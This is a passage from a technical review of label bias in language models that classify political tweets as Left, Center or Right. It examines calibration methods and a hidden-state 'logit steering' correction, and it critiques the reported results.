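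The size of the effect depends heavily on the calculation. In the most cautious one, naming the Greens made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely. In one comparable with the human study, the increase was 45.6 points, while for the human coders it was 22. The 13.9-point figure is roughly an average over all the statements, many of which have a position so clear that no party name would change the label. The 45.6-point figure is closer to the effect on a statement whose label is in doubt.

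Party names shifted the models' labels in both directions, so they don't produce a left lean on their own. If they affect ideology labels in the same way, they could produce one in a collection that mentions left-wing parties more often than right-wing ones. Relying on a name is sometimes reasonable, because a vague promise of an "objective" immigration policy may well mean something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party.

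### Stereotypes about the writer

Dubreuil and colleagues tested whether models infer a stance from how a person writes. They had five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, label posts as for or against a politician or policy. A separate program had identified tweets in African American English, and a readability formula had sorted other posts from simple to complex. For each stance, they compared the models' recall between groups of writers. A difference of zero means a model recognizes the stance equally well in both groups.

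Dialect made little difference. The average gap, ignoring its direction, was between 0.04 and 0.09 for every model. Only 339 tweets were in African American English, or about 56 for each combination of politician and stance if they were spread evenly across the three politicians and two stances. With so few tweets, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.05. Only one model, Flan-T5, showed the association between the dialect and opposition to Donald Trump that the paper's abstract mentions, and the effect was small.

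The complexity of a post had larger effects, with average gaps from 0.07 for Llama to 0.20 for Falcon. Mistral was much worse at recognizing opposition to marijuana in simply written posts than in complex ones, with a gap of about 0.4. But the errors had no consistent political direction. Several models tended to label complex posts as favorable to Barack Obama, while GPT-3.5 and Llama tended to label them as opposed to gay rights. Such stereotypes may explain errors on particular topics, but they probably don't cause a general preference for "Left".

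Llama 3 8B gave neither "favor" nor "against" for 61 percent of the tweets about politicians, although the prompt allowed only those two answers. A researcher who ignores the generated text and compares only the scores of the two words gets a label for every tweet, including those for which the model would have written something else. A small general tendency to score one word higher could then determine many of the labels.

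### The readout hypothesis

Xia and colleagues argue that Qwen's hidden states contain a usable distinction between Left, Center and Right, but that the readout, the model's final step, overrides it with a strong preference for "Left".

As evidence, Xia and colleagues plotted the hidden states at layer 28 of both models. They reduced each hidden state to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the plots, Left, Center and Right tweets appear in roughly that order along one direction, and the Center tweets form a dense band. The analysis doesn't use the annotators' labels, so this order suggests that ideology, or something closely related to it, is a prominent feature of the hidden states.

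The plots cover only two facets, which Xia and colleagues call Globalization and Economy. Globalization is presumably MITweet's Diplomatic Strategy, and Economy one of its two economic facets. The plots omit Personal Right and Military Force, where Llama-3 scored lowest and its hidden states might be much less orderly. Xia and colleagues also give no measure of how much the three groups overlap. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so the distinction seen at layer 28 could still be lost in the last four layers before the readout.

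### Ideology as a direction in the hidden state

Other studies make it plausible that hidden states contain ideological information. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to train a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each probe multiplies the numbers in the hidden state by learned weights and adds the results to score how Republican the tweet appears. Tam evaluated the probes by AUC, the probability that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was at most 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and reached 0.945. Yet the model was right only 64.4 percent of the time when Tam asked it directly for the author's party.

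Tam points out that the probe's AUC of 0.945 and the model's accuracy of 64.4 percent are not directly comparable, but the probe's accuracy can be estimated from its scores. At layer 18, the average scores for the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve and the parties have equal numbers of tweets, a single cut-off would classify about 83 percent of tweets correctly, nearly 20 points above the accuracy of the model's answers.

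The gap could come from the probe's training rather than the readout. The probe learned from a huge number of labeled tweets, while the model had no examples. The probe could have learned which topics and phrases each party used in those years, or even individual members' styles if their tweets appeared in both the training and test data. The model might represent all these features without connecting them to a party. The 64.4 percent figure also doesn't show whether the wrong answers favored one party.

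In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues trained probes on eight open models to distinguish left-wing from right-wing statements, separately for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. Average accuracy was between 92 and 96 percent at the best layers. But left and right didn't fall cleanly along one axis. In Llama 3 8B, support for free markets, which counts as right-wing in their scheme, partly overlapped with support for civil liberty, which counts as left-wing. Probes trained on a single left-right axis did well on similar statements and worse on questions from other political tests. A model's internal ordering could therefore easily differ from the annotators' on MITweet's Personal Right facet, which counts individual rights as Right.

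A probe can show that a model's hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Zhang's master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), applies this test to labeling. Zhang used the voting records of members of Congress to find a liberal-conservative direction in the outputs of the models' attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. Zhang then shifted those outputs along this direction while three models labeled 240 invented political statements as liberal, neutral or conservative.

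The labels changed, most consistently in Llama 2 7B, where the correlation between the push and the average label was between −0.72 and −0.99, depending on how many attention heads Zhang altered. A direction related to ideology can therefore affect a model's labels, at least when the push is large, but it may have much less effect without a push.

Zhang describes a contrast effect in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, in which pushing the models to the left made them label more statements conservative. If so, a left-leaning internal state would make Qwen assign too many Right labels, the opposite of what Xia and colleagues found. However, Zhang also reports scoring "liberal" as 2 and "conservative" as −2, which would reverse the meaning of the published correlations, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations mostly had the opposite sign from the other two models,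 so no single rule connects a model's internal position to its labels.

### Different causes, same confusion matrix

Xia and colleagues infer the readout's preference partly from the confusion matrix, but several other faults would produce the same matrix. The next table gives invented scores for three tweets under three faults, in the order Left, Center, Right.

| Annotators' label | Word "Left" scores too high | Text placed too far left | No information about the text |
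|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.5, 0.5, −1.0 | 3.0, 0.5, −3.0 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.0 |
| Center | 2.5, 0.5, 0.0 | 2.0, 0.5, −2.0 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.0 |
| Right | 1.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.0 |

Left has the highest score in every cell, so all three faults cause complete collapse. In the first column of scores, subtracting 2.5 from the Left score corrects all three labels. In the last column, the tweets have identical scores, so no adjustment to the scores can separate them.

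Even the distinction between the hidden state and the readout is less sharp than the hypothesis suggests. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the readout has no fixed bonus for any word. The score for Left is the product of a list of weights, w_L, and the hidden state, h. If h̄ is the average hidden state over all the tweets and d is the difference between one tweet's hidden state and that average, then

z_L = w_L · h̄ + w_L · d

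The first term is the same for every tweet, so it acts as a fixed preference, while the second depends on the tweet. A strong preference for "Left" therefore comes from the weights and the average hidden state together. Much of that average probably reflects the prompt, which is identical for every tweet, so rewording the prompt can change the preference even if the readout stays the same.

### An experiment to separate the causes

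The most informative experiment would record the label scores and final hidden state for the same tweets, then compare how well each separates Left from Right. For the scores, a researcher can subtract the Right score from the Left score and calculate the AUC of the difference. For the hidden state, the researcher can train a probe on some topics and test it on others, so that it can't succeed just by recognizing the topic.

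If the score difference separates the tweets about as well as the probe does, the information has reached the scores, and a fixed preference or a general shift to the left is hiding it. If the probe does much better, the readout does not use information that the hidden state contains, as Xia and colleagues suspect. If neither does well, the problem is earlier in the model. The researcher should make this comparison separately for each facet, since the answer may differ between facets such as Economic Orientation and Personal Right.

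Researchers could replace "Left", "Center" and "Right" with arbitrary codes and rotate the codes among the three positions to separate a preference for the word "Left" from a tendency to place texts too far left. Only the tendency to misplace texts should remain after this change. To check whether the model uses the direction that the probe finds, they can move a Right tweet's hidden state along that direction by the typical distance between Left and Right tweets and see whether the scores change accordingly.

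OLMo 3 would be a good model for this experiment because its training data and its base and intermediate versions are public. Each version could classify the same tweets, with a few labeled examples in the prompt so that the base model gives usable answers. Comparing the results would show whether the lean is already there after pretraining or appears only with tuning.

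## Removing a fixed preference for one label

If a model favors "Left" by about the same amount on every text, a researcher can estimate that amount once and subtract it every time. The simplest corrections do this, treating the lean as a label prior, which is a preference for one answer regardless of the text. They leave the model unchanged, and most need no labeled texts. The four main methods date from 2021 to 2023, and their inventors tested them mostly on film reviews, exam questions and similar material, not on left-right labels.

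### From a prior to a corrected label

Suppose a researcher has estimated a prior of 0.70 for Left, 0.20 for Center and 0.10 for Right. These are the probabilities the model would give a text that contained no evidence for any label. To correct the model's prediction for a text, the researcher divides the probability of each label by that label's prior, then rescales the three results so that they add up to one.

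| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| First text, model's probabilities | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| First text, after division | 0.86 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| First text, after rescaling | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Second text, model's probabilities | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Second text, after division | 1.14 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Second text, after rescaling | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

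The first text changes from Left to Right, and the second stays Left. The prior for Left is seven times the prior for Right, so a text is now labeled Left only if the model gives Left more than seven times the probability it gives Right. That ratio is 2.4 for the first text and 10 for the second.

Dividing by the prior has the same effect as subtracting its logarithm from the raw score. Here the correction lowers every text's Left score by 1.95 and Center score by 0.69 relative to its Right score. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the prior.

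### Estimating the prior from a text without content

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first of these methods, contextual calibration. It replaced the text to be classified with "N/A" and kept the rest of the prompt. A model with no preference should then give every label the same probability. In one prompt, which contained a negative and a positive film review as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent probability of being positive.

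They averaged the probabilities from three such inputs: "N/A", an empty text and a placeholder for a hidden word. The correction is

q = W p, with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹

where p holds the label probabilities for a real text and p_cf holds the averages for the content-free inputs. The matrix W multiplies each label's probability by one over its content-free probability, which is the division in the table. The corrected label is the one with the highest value in q.

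Zhao and colleagues traced the preference to three sources: GPT-3 favored labels that were frequent among the examples in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. Reordering the same four examples could change GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. On a set of articles with equal numbers in 14 categories, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The first two sources require examples in the prompt, so they can't explain a preference in a zero-shot test such as the one in which Qwen reportedly collapsed.

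Contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But a model's answer to a content-free input such as "N/A" may not reveal a political prior. The model could reasonably answer "Center" to that input and still favor Left whenever a text mentions taxes or abortion. If its content-free probabilities were 0.10 for Left, 0.80 for Center and 0.10 for Right, the correction would make Center predictions much rarer but leave the odds of Left against Right unchanged.

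A similar preference appears in hate-speech detection. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), Fei, Hou and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open model from 2021, random English words in place of a tweet, and it preferred neither "hate" nor "neutral". When they drew the random words from the tweets in the dataset, the probability of "hate" rose to 0.95, so the topic's vocabulary alone was enough to trigger the preference.

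Their method, domain-context calibration, uses such scrambled texts to estimate the prior. The researcher pools the words of the unlabeled texts, draws as many at random as an average text contains, and records the model's label probabilities. After M draws, the prior for label y is

prior(y) = (1/M) × Σ p(y | random text j)

Fei and colleagues used 20 draws, then divided by the prior as before. This raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 across 24 datasets from about 49 to 59, while contextual calibration reached 50.

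For MITweet, the scrambled texts would contain words such as "abortion" and "Ukraine" without the sentences that take a side. They are closer to real tweets than "N/A" is, but using them would not detect a lean that appears only in response to complete arguments. Also, if most of the tweets are Left, most of the words come from Left tweets, so the prior could include some real evidence of the tweets' positions.

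Both kinds of artificial text can also create a bias. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, which favors a positive answer. On this task, Google's PaLM 2-S model was 81.2 percent accurate without calibration, 56.9 percent with contextual calibration and 65.6 percent with domain-context calibration. A political prompt that pairs a tweet with a stance target or a description of a facet has a similar two-part structure.

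### Estimating the prior from the texts themselves

Zhou and colleagues avoid artificial texts altogether. In their method, batch calibration, the model labels a batch of real texts, and the researcher averages the log-probability of each label over the batch. The corrected score for label y is

corrected score(y) = log p(y | x) − (1/M) × Σ log p(y | xᵢ)

where x is the text to be labeled and x₁ to x_M are the texts in the batch. If the model gives Left a high probability on all of them, the average for Left is high and the correction is large. The researcher can update the averages as new texts arrive, and about ten texts were enough for good results. Across 13 tasks, batch calibration raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 66.2 to 74.4 percent, while the two methods based on artificial texts lowered it slightly.

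*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested these methods on models that had collapsed. Guo and Yuan gave five models equal numbers of examples for each of two labels and varied the words used as labels. Two were ordinary language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, and three were diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words over several rounds. With eight examples in the prompt, 45 of the 86 combinations of model and word pair they compared had collapsed toward one word.

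Contextual and domain-context calibration each repaired 16 of the 45 cases. Batch calibration restored the balance between the two labels in all 45 and accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the corrected labels were unrelated to the texts.

The experiment also shows how often a preference is weaker on content-free inputs than on real texts. Guo and Yuan compared the preference on content-free inputs with the average preference on real texts in the 38 most severe cases. In 18 of them, the preference on content-free inputs was less than 55 percent of the average on real texts, and contextual calibration never worked. When the proportion was at least 80 percent, the method worked in four cases out of five.

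Batch calibration had an advantage in this test because half the texts belonged to each label. The method treats any difference between the labels' average scores as bias, even when the difference arises because one label is more common.

### When most of the texts really are Left

Annotators marked 89 percent of the tweets on MITweet's Justice Orientation facet as Left. Suppose a model separates these tweets very well from the rest, with Center and Right combined into one label for simplicity. Let the margin be the Left score minus the score for the combined label. In this example, the margin is normally distributed within each group, with a mean of +2 for Left tweets and −2 for the others, and a standard deviation of 1. With the usual cut-off at zero, the model labels about 98 percent of the tweets correctly.

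Batch calibration moves the cut-off to the average margin of the whole batch:

0.89 × 2 + 0.11 × (−2) = 1.56

A third of the Left tweets fall below this new cut-off, so accuracy drops to about 71 percent. The predicted share of Left falls from 89 to 60 percent. In a collection with equal numbers of the two labels, the average margin would be zero and the predictions would not change.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes a related correction, which assumes that the true labels are equally common. The paper acknowledges that this is often false and names it as the main limitation. A researcher who knew the true shares could multiply them back in after the division, but political researchers often run a study to find out those shares.

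Labeled texts reduce the risk of overcorrection. Zhou and colleagues describe a version of batch calibration that multiplies the correction by an adjustable strength, where 0 leaves the model's scores unchanged and 1 applies the full correction. They choose the strength that works best on a labeled sample. This raised average accuracy on their tasks by only about a point, to 75.3 percent. The gain could be much larger on a facet such as Justice Orientation, because the best strength on a sample with the same mix of labels should be well below 1.

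*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) instead uses labels to select a small sample with equal numbers of each label. It computes each label's average log-probability on this sample, then subtracts that average from the label's score on every other text. In the Justice Orientation example, a balanced sample would have an average margin of zero, so the method would correctly leave the model's predictions unchanged. About 100 labeled questions gave stable results.

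Even 100 balanced labels can be hard to find. MITweet has only 17 tweets labeled Center on the Church-State Relations facet, so the largest balanced sample has 51 tweets and uses all 17. A researcher would also have to label many tweets to find enough with the rare label.

Bhatt and Ivanova compared their method with the other two on Llama 3.1 8B. The results most relevant to classifying text as left, center or right come from two datasets, each with three labels, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The figures are accuracies in percent.

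| Dataset and version of the model | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, base | 49.0 | 60.7 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| SNLI, instruction-tuned | 53.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MNLI, base | 49.2 | 57.9 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| MNLI, instruction-tuned | 59.7 | 64.1 | 63.3 | 64.4 |

The corrections helped in every row, though the base model generally gained more. The likely benefit for Xia and colleagues' models therefore depends on which version they used, which is unknown. All of these datasets had equal numbers of each label, so the results don't show how well the methods work when some labels are more common than others. On four sets of multiple-choice exam questions, contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points, so a correction that helps on one task can greatly reduce accuracy on another.

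### Moving or renaming the answers

Some prompts list the answers as options, such as "A. Left, B. Center, C. Right". The model may then favor a letter or a place in the list. To remove this preference, Zheng and colleagues rotate the answers through the letters. For three options, the model sees each text three times, so that Left appears once as A, once as B and once as C. The prior for letter d is

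prior(d) = softmax[(1/3) × Σ log p(d | text, rotation k)]

where the sum covers the three rotations. Each letter has been paired once with each answer, so the model's preferences among the answers add the same amount to every letter and drop out. What remains is the preference for the letter or its position. The researcher estimates this prior on a few texts, perhaps 5 percent, averages the results, and divides the letter probabilities of all the other texts by the average. The method needs no human labels. For GPT-3.5, which didn't return probabilities, Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question and used their frequencies.

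This method can't remove a preference for the word "Left". Zheng and colleagues assume that any preference for an answer's content is the model's "true belief", so their formula keeps it. If a model chooses Left whether it is option A, B or C, the method will change nothing. Rotating the labels among the letters is still a useful check. If the model keeps favoring the same letter, the format of the prompt is responsible. If it keeps favoring Left, the cause must be either the word or the model's reading of the text.

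Rotating an ordered scale also produces odd lists, such as Center, Right, Left. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) instead uses the natural and reversed orders, and estimates a separate content-free prior for each. This keeps the list readable, but with three labels, Center is in the middle both times, so the two orders alone can't separate a preference for Center from a preference for the middle option.

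Another option is to replace the label words. Fei and colleagues tried this on hate speech detection, replacing "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against" or with the letters X and Y. The new names removed the preference that the topic's vocabulary had triggered. But GPT-J did best with the original names after domain-context calibration, probably because "hate", unlike X, describes what to look for. Replacing "Left" and "Right" with codes might likewise remove a lean but make the task harder.

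A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a label such as "social responsibility" takes several. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the standard calibration methods worked poorly when labels had several tokens, and proposed a version that adjusts for length. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, this version did best on datasets with such labels. However, it repaired none of the 15 collapsed cases on which Guo and Yuan tried it, so label length evidently did not cause those collapses.

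### One prior for twelve facets

A model's lean can differ between issues. Suppose its Left score is 1.5 too high on one issue and 0.5 too low on another, and the two issues have equal numbers of tweets. Subtracting the average error of 0.5 from every Left score reduces the first issue's error to 1.0 too high but doubles the second's to 1.0 too low.

Estimating a separate prior for each facet avoids this, but it makes lopsided labels a bigger problem for batch calibration, because some MITweet facets are far more one-sided than the dataset as a whole. A prior estimated from a pooled batch therefore fits few facets, while calibrating on a batch from one facet can correct for that facet's real majority as if it were bias. Content-free priors estimated separately for each facet don't depend on the mix of labels, but they may miss much of the model's lean.

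Reusing a correction is generally risky. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections estimated for one dataset, model or prompt to another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 22 percent of transfers between datasets succeeded, and only 10 percent of those between models or between prompts. Priors for option letters seem to transfer better, since Zheng and colleagues found that they carried over reasonably well from one academic subject to another. For a preference among the labels themselves, researchers will probably need to re-estimate the prior after every change to the prompt, including a change of facet.

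Even one prior per facet may be too coarse. Li and colleagues found that models tended to answer "for" when a text's tone was positive and "against" when it was negative. These opposite errors partly cancel out in the average. Li and colleagues concluded that a single overall prior was unsuitable for stance detection and trained a correction that varies with the text. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't compare their method with a fixed prior, so the size of the difference is unknown.

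### What a fixed shift cannot change

Subtracting the same amount from every text's Left score doesn't change how the texts rank by the gap between their Left and Right scores. It can only move the cut-offs between the labels. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* defends the method on this basis, arguing that the probabilities may be badly wrong as long as the model mostly ranks the texts correctly. With one of Zhao and colleagues' film-review prompts, for example, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive, but raising the cut-off for a positive label from 0.50 to 0.68 gave 94 percent accuracy.

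No cut-off helps when the ranking is poor, as in the nine cases where batch calibration balanced the labels but didn't restore accuracy.

The ranking can also be backwards, as with the abortion tweets on MITweet's Personal Right facet if the model uses the everyday meaning of "left". Lowering the Left score enough would make the model label nearly every tweet on the facet Right. Llama-3's accuracy and macro-F1 there would rise sharply, but the model would still not distinguish one position from the other. When most tweets on a facet have the same label, a large improvement after a correction may mean only that the model now gives the most common answer.

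### Tests on political labels

No published study seems to have tested these methods on left, center and right labels. In 2025, *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* noted that nobody had systematically measured label bias even in political questionnaires, where a preference for "agree" could be mistaken for an opinion. It also cites *Beyond Performance* (2024), a general study that compared contextual and domain-context calibration with fine-tuning on 16 labeled examples and found that substantial label bias remained after correction.

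The closest evidence on political text comes from two of the 24 datasets in Fei and colleagues' study. Both contain tweets labeled as for, against or neither, one on atheism and the other on feminism. The study tested GPT-J with eight examples and RoBERTa-large with none, and measured performance by macro-F1.

| Model and topic | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
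|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, atheism | 23.2 | 23.0 | 27.4 |
| GPT-J, feminism | 40.4 | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, atheism | 23.7 | 19.5 | 28.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, feminism | 22.4 | 28.0 | 29.4 |

Domain-context calibration improved every score, while contextual calibration made three of the four worse. But judging by the label counts for the full collections, random guessing would score about 30 on either topic, and only GPT-J's score on feminism was clearly higher. Domain-context calibration raised that score by 0.9 points, but GPT-J's uncorrected scores had a standard deviation of 10 across different sets of examples. The main problem for these older models seems to have been recognizing the stance at all.

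Guo and Yuan tested "right" and "left" as labels for texts unrelated to politics. With eight examples, two of the diffusion models answered "right" every time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote "right" for only 1 percent of the texts, although more than 30 percent of its answers were neither word. Qwen3.5 used the two words about equally. A model can therefore strongly prefer one of these words even when the text has no political content, and which word it prefers varies by model. In some of Llama-3's tests, the scores favored a different word than the generated text did. A researcher who corrects the scores therefore needs to take the labels from those scores rather than from the generated text.

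Measuring how much of left prediction collapse comes from a fixed preference would require the three label scores that Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B give each MITweet tweet. A researcher could then apply contextual, domain-context and batch calibration to those scores, first with one prior for the whole dataset and then with one for each facet, and report recall for every label. The comparison should also include the best fixed correction, found by trying different amounts to subtract from the Left and Center scores on labeled training tweets. If a fixed correction brought recall for Center and Right close to recall for Left without sharply lowering recall for Left, the preference would explain most of the collapse.

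Xia and colleagues attribute the collapse to a fixed preference for one label, but they compared their correction only with different prompts and fine-tuned models. Their correction depends on the model's hidden state for each tweet and needs labeled examples from every facet. Because they did not compare it with a fixed correction, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement required the hidden states or the labeled examples.

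## Adjusting the label scores with probes on the hidden state

A fixed correction changes the label scores by the same amount for every text. Xia and colleagues proposed logit steering, which uses the model's hidden state to calculate a separate correction for each text. They report that it raised accuracy on MITweet by about 20 points. Most of that gain could come from learning which label is most common on each facet, but the macro-F1 scores suggest that the method also learned something from the tweets.

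### Two probes and three equations

The language model stays frozen, so training doesn't change its weights. For each text, the researcher records the hidden state h and the three label scores z_L, z_C and z_R. Two probes then each turn the hidden state into a single number:

s = v_s · h + b_s

g = softplus(v_g · h + b_g)

Here v_s and v_g are lists of weights, with one weight for each number in the hidden state, and b_s and b_g are constants. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), turns any number into a positive one. So s can have either sign, while g is always above zero. The new scores are

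new z_L = z_L − s − g/2

new z_C = z_C + μg

new z_R = z_R + μs − g/2

where μ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method also learns. A positive s moves the text to the right, a negative s moves it to the left, and g favors Center over both sides.

Suppose a text has scores of 2.0 for Left, 0.5 for Center and 0.8 for Right, and the probes give s = 0.9 and g = 0.4, with μ = 0.5.

| | Left | Center | Right |
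|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Change due to s | −0.90 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Change due to g | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| New score | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Original probability | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| New probability | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The label changes from Left to Right. Subtracting the first equation from the third shows why:

new z_R − new z_L = (z_R − z_L) + (1 + μ)s

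The two g/2 terms cancel, so only s and μ affect the choice between Left and Right. In the example, Right gains 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 on Left, which is just enough to overcome Left's original lead of 1.2.

In practice, μ controls how s affects Center relative to Left and Right. If μ is 0, s changes only the Left score, so Center gains as much on Left as Right does. If μ is 1, s moves Left and Right by equal amounts in opposite directions, and Center stays halfway between them. Xia and colleagues describe μ as the share of the score taken from one label that the method gives back to the others, but nothing has to be given back, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

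The equations suit a model that predicts Center too rarely. Because g can't be negative, the method cannot lower Center's score relative to both Left and Right on every text. It could help a model that overuses Center, like most of the models Kennedy and colleagues tested on news, but only if s correctly identified the side of each text.

### Simpler methods inside the equations

If all the weights in v_s and v_g are zero, s and g are the same for every text, and logit steering becomes a fixed correction. For example, with μ = 0, b_s = 1.5 and g close to zero, it subtracts 1.5 from every Left score. Nonzero weights can have the same effect, because the hidden states share a large component, their average over all the tweets, which v_s turns into a constant. An improvement from logit steering therefore doesn't show that the correction needed to vary between texts.

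The method also contains an ordinary classifier. Xia and colleagues take h from one fixed layer, "e.g., the final layer", without stating which layer they used for the results. If h is the vector that enters the readout, then z_L = w_L · h and z_R = w_R · h, where w_L and w_R are the readout's weights, and the gap between the new scores is

new z_R − new z_L = [w_R − w_L + (1 + μ)v_s] · h + (1 + μ)b_s

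Training can set v_s to any values, so the expression in brackets can become any set of weights. For the choice between Left and Right, the method is then equivalent to training a new linear classifier on the hidden state. Training starts from the model's own preference but can overwrite it completely. If h comes from an earlier layer, however, the original scores still contribute separately.

The readout hypothesis is that the model represents a tweet's position well but gives "Left" too high a score. A new classifier's success would not by itself confirm this, because the classifier could succeed even if the model had no such preference, by learning from thousands of labels what MITweet's annotators meant by left and right.

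### Learning from a fifth of the labels

Xia and colleagues train the probes by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log p(y) over the labeled texts, where p(y) is the new probability of the annotators' label. For the text in the example, the loss falls from 1.62 to 0.94 if the annotators marked it Right and rises from 0.42 to 1.09 if they marked it Left. Each labeled text counts equally, so the most common label on a facet has the most influence. On Personal Right, raising the Right score for every tweet is therefore an easy way to lower the loss.

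They trained on 20 percent of the labels for each facet. Twenty percent of the whole dataset is about 3,420 labels, ranging from 703 on Personal Right to 14 on Church-State Relations. This is far fewer than the 11,992 labels in the usual training set, but far more than the fifteen or so examples in their few-shot prompt. Part of the advantage over prompting may therefore come from the extra labels.

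The method trains 8,195 parameters for Llama-3-8B and 7,171 for Qwen-2.5-7B, although Xia and colleagues write that it trains "only a handful of scalar parameters". Each of the two probes has one weight for every number in the hidden state, which is 4,096 weights for Llama and 3,584 for Qwen. The two constants and μ add three more parameters. These totals are tiny fractions of the models' billions of weights, but they are large compared with 14 labels.

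It is unclear whether each facet has its own pair of probes. The description of the experiment mentions "a single vector v", although the method needs two. A single pair for all facets could work only if the prompt named the facet, because otherwise a tweet would have the same hidden state for every facet.

A probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit its training labels perfectly, even if they have been shuffled. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a probe with similar proportions, trained on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, with up to 4,096 numbers per hidden state. The paper acknowledges that the probe's accuracy on those prompts shows only that this set can be separated. For comparison, it reports results for the same kind of probe trained on harmless pairs of topics, such as food and technology. A similar check on MITweet would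 be to retrain the probes on shuffled labels and confirm that their accuracy on new tweets drops sharply.

The accuracy of such a probe means something only on tweets it hasn't seen. Xia and colleagues don't mention removing the training tweets from the test, and they describe the results as covering "the full MITweet benchmark". Separating the two is standard practice, so this may just be an omission in the text. But if the test did include the training fifth, and the probes had fitted it perfectly, Qwen's accuracy on the remaining tweets would be only

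(65.88 − 20) / 0.80 = 57.4 percent

and Llama's would be 58.5 percent. Both are below the 62.4 percent that a fixed rule gets by always giving a facet's most common label.

### How the results compare with trained models

The next table compares logit steering with models trained on MITweet in the usual way. The accuracy and macro-F1 are averages over the twelve facets, on the assumption that Xia and colleagues averaged their scores the same way.

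| Model or rule | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the facet's commonest label | 62.4 | 25.2 |
| BERT | 62.50 | 41.72 |
| RoBERTa | 63.75 | 42.78 |
| BERTweet | 64.51 | 42.27 |
| BERTweet with indicator words | 65.88 | 42.68 |
| BICo | 66.79 | 47.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with logit steering | 65.88 | 48.38 |
| Llama-3-8B with logit steering | 66.83 | 50.84 |

The first four trained models come from the 2023 paper in which Liu and colleagues introduced the dataset. The indicator words, which they added to the tweet, are 18 terms typical of each facet, such as "insurance" and "tax" for Economic Equality. BICo, a method Liu and colleagues published in 2024, starts from BERTweet, encodes the written definitions of the facets and labels, and trains the model to place each tweet near the definition of its label.

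Xia and colleagues report lower scores for the trained models than the original table does. They give BERTweet the scores that belong to BERT, list RoBERTa at 59.80 percent accuracy and 38.50 macro-F1, figures that don't appear in the original table, and leave out BICo. Their table therefore shows steered Llama 4.3 points ahead of the best trained model on accuracy, when its real lead over BICo is 0.04 points. Steered Qwen's accuracy of 65.88 percent is 0.9 points below BICo's and identical to that of BERTweet with indicator words. The match may be a coincidence, but it is worth checking given the other errors in the table.

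Both steered models still beat BICo on macro-F1, Qwen by 1.1 points and Llama by 3.5. Xia and colleagues report a single figure for each model and don't measure how much it would change with a different fifth of the labels. When Liu and colleagues trained their models five times, macro-F1 had standard deviations of 1.1 to 3.4 points. Qwen's lead over BICo could easily be due to chance, and Llama's might be too. The gains of 12 and 13 points over zero-shot prompting are too large to be explained by chance.

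Matching BICo would still be a good result, because logit steering uses less than a third as many labels. But it relies on a much larger language model. Qwen and Llama have 7 and 8 billion parameters, while BERTweet has about 135 million.

Scores from different papers are easy to confuse. RoBERTa's macro-F1 of 50.7 in the experiments by Chatterjee and Bauer seems to pool all the labels, though it is apparently the same number as steered Llama's score. RoBERTa's twelve facet scores in the same experiment average only 37.5.

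### What the probes may have learned

A rule that always gives each facet's most common label would produce most of the improvement in accuracy. It would raise Qwen's accuracy from 44.93 to 62.4 percent, which is 17.5 of the 21 points Qwen gained. For Llama, it would produce 15.4 of the 20 points gained. The steered Qwen and Llama models are only 3.5 and 4.4 points more accurate than this rule, respectively.

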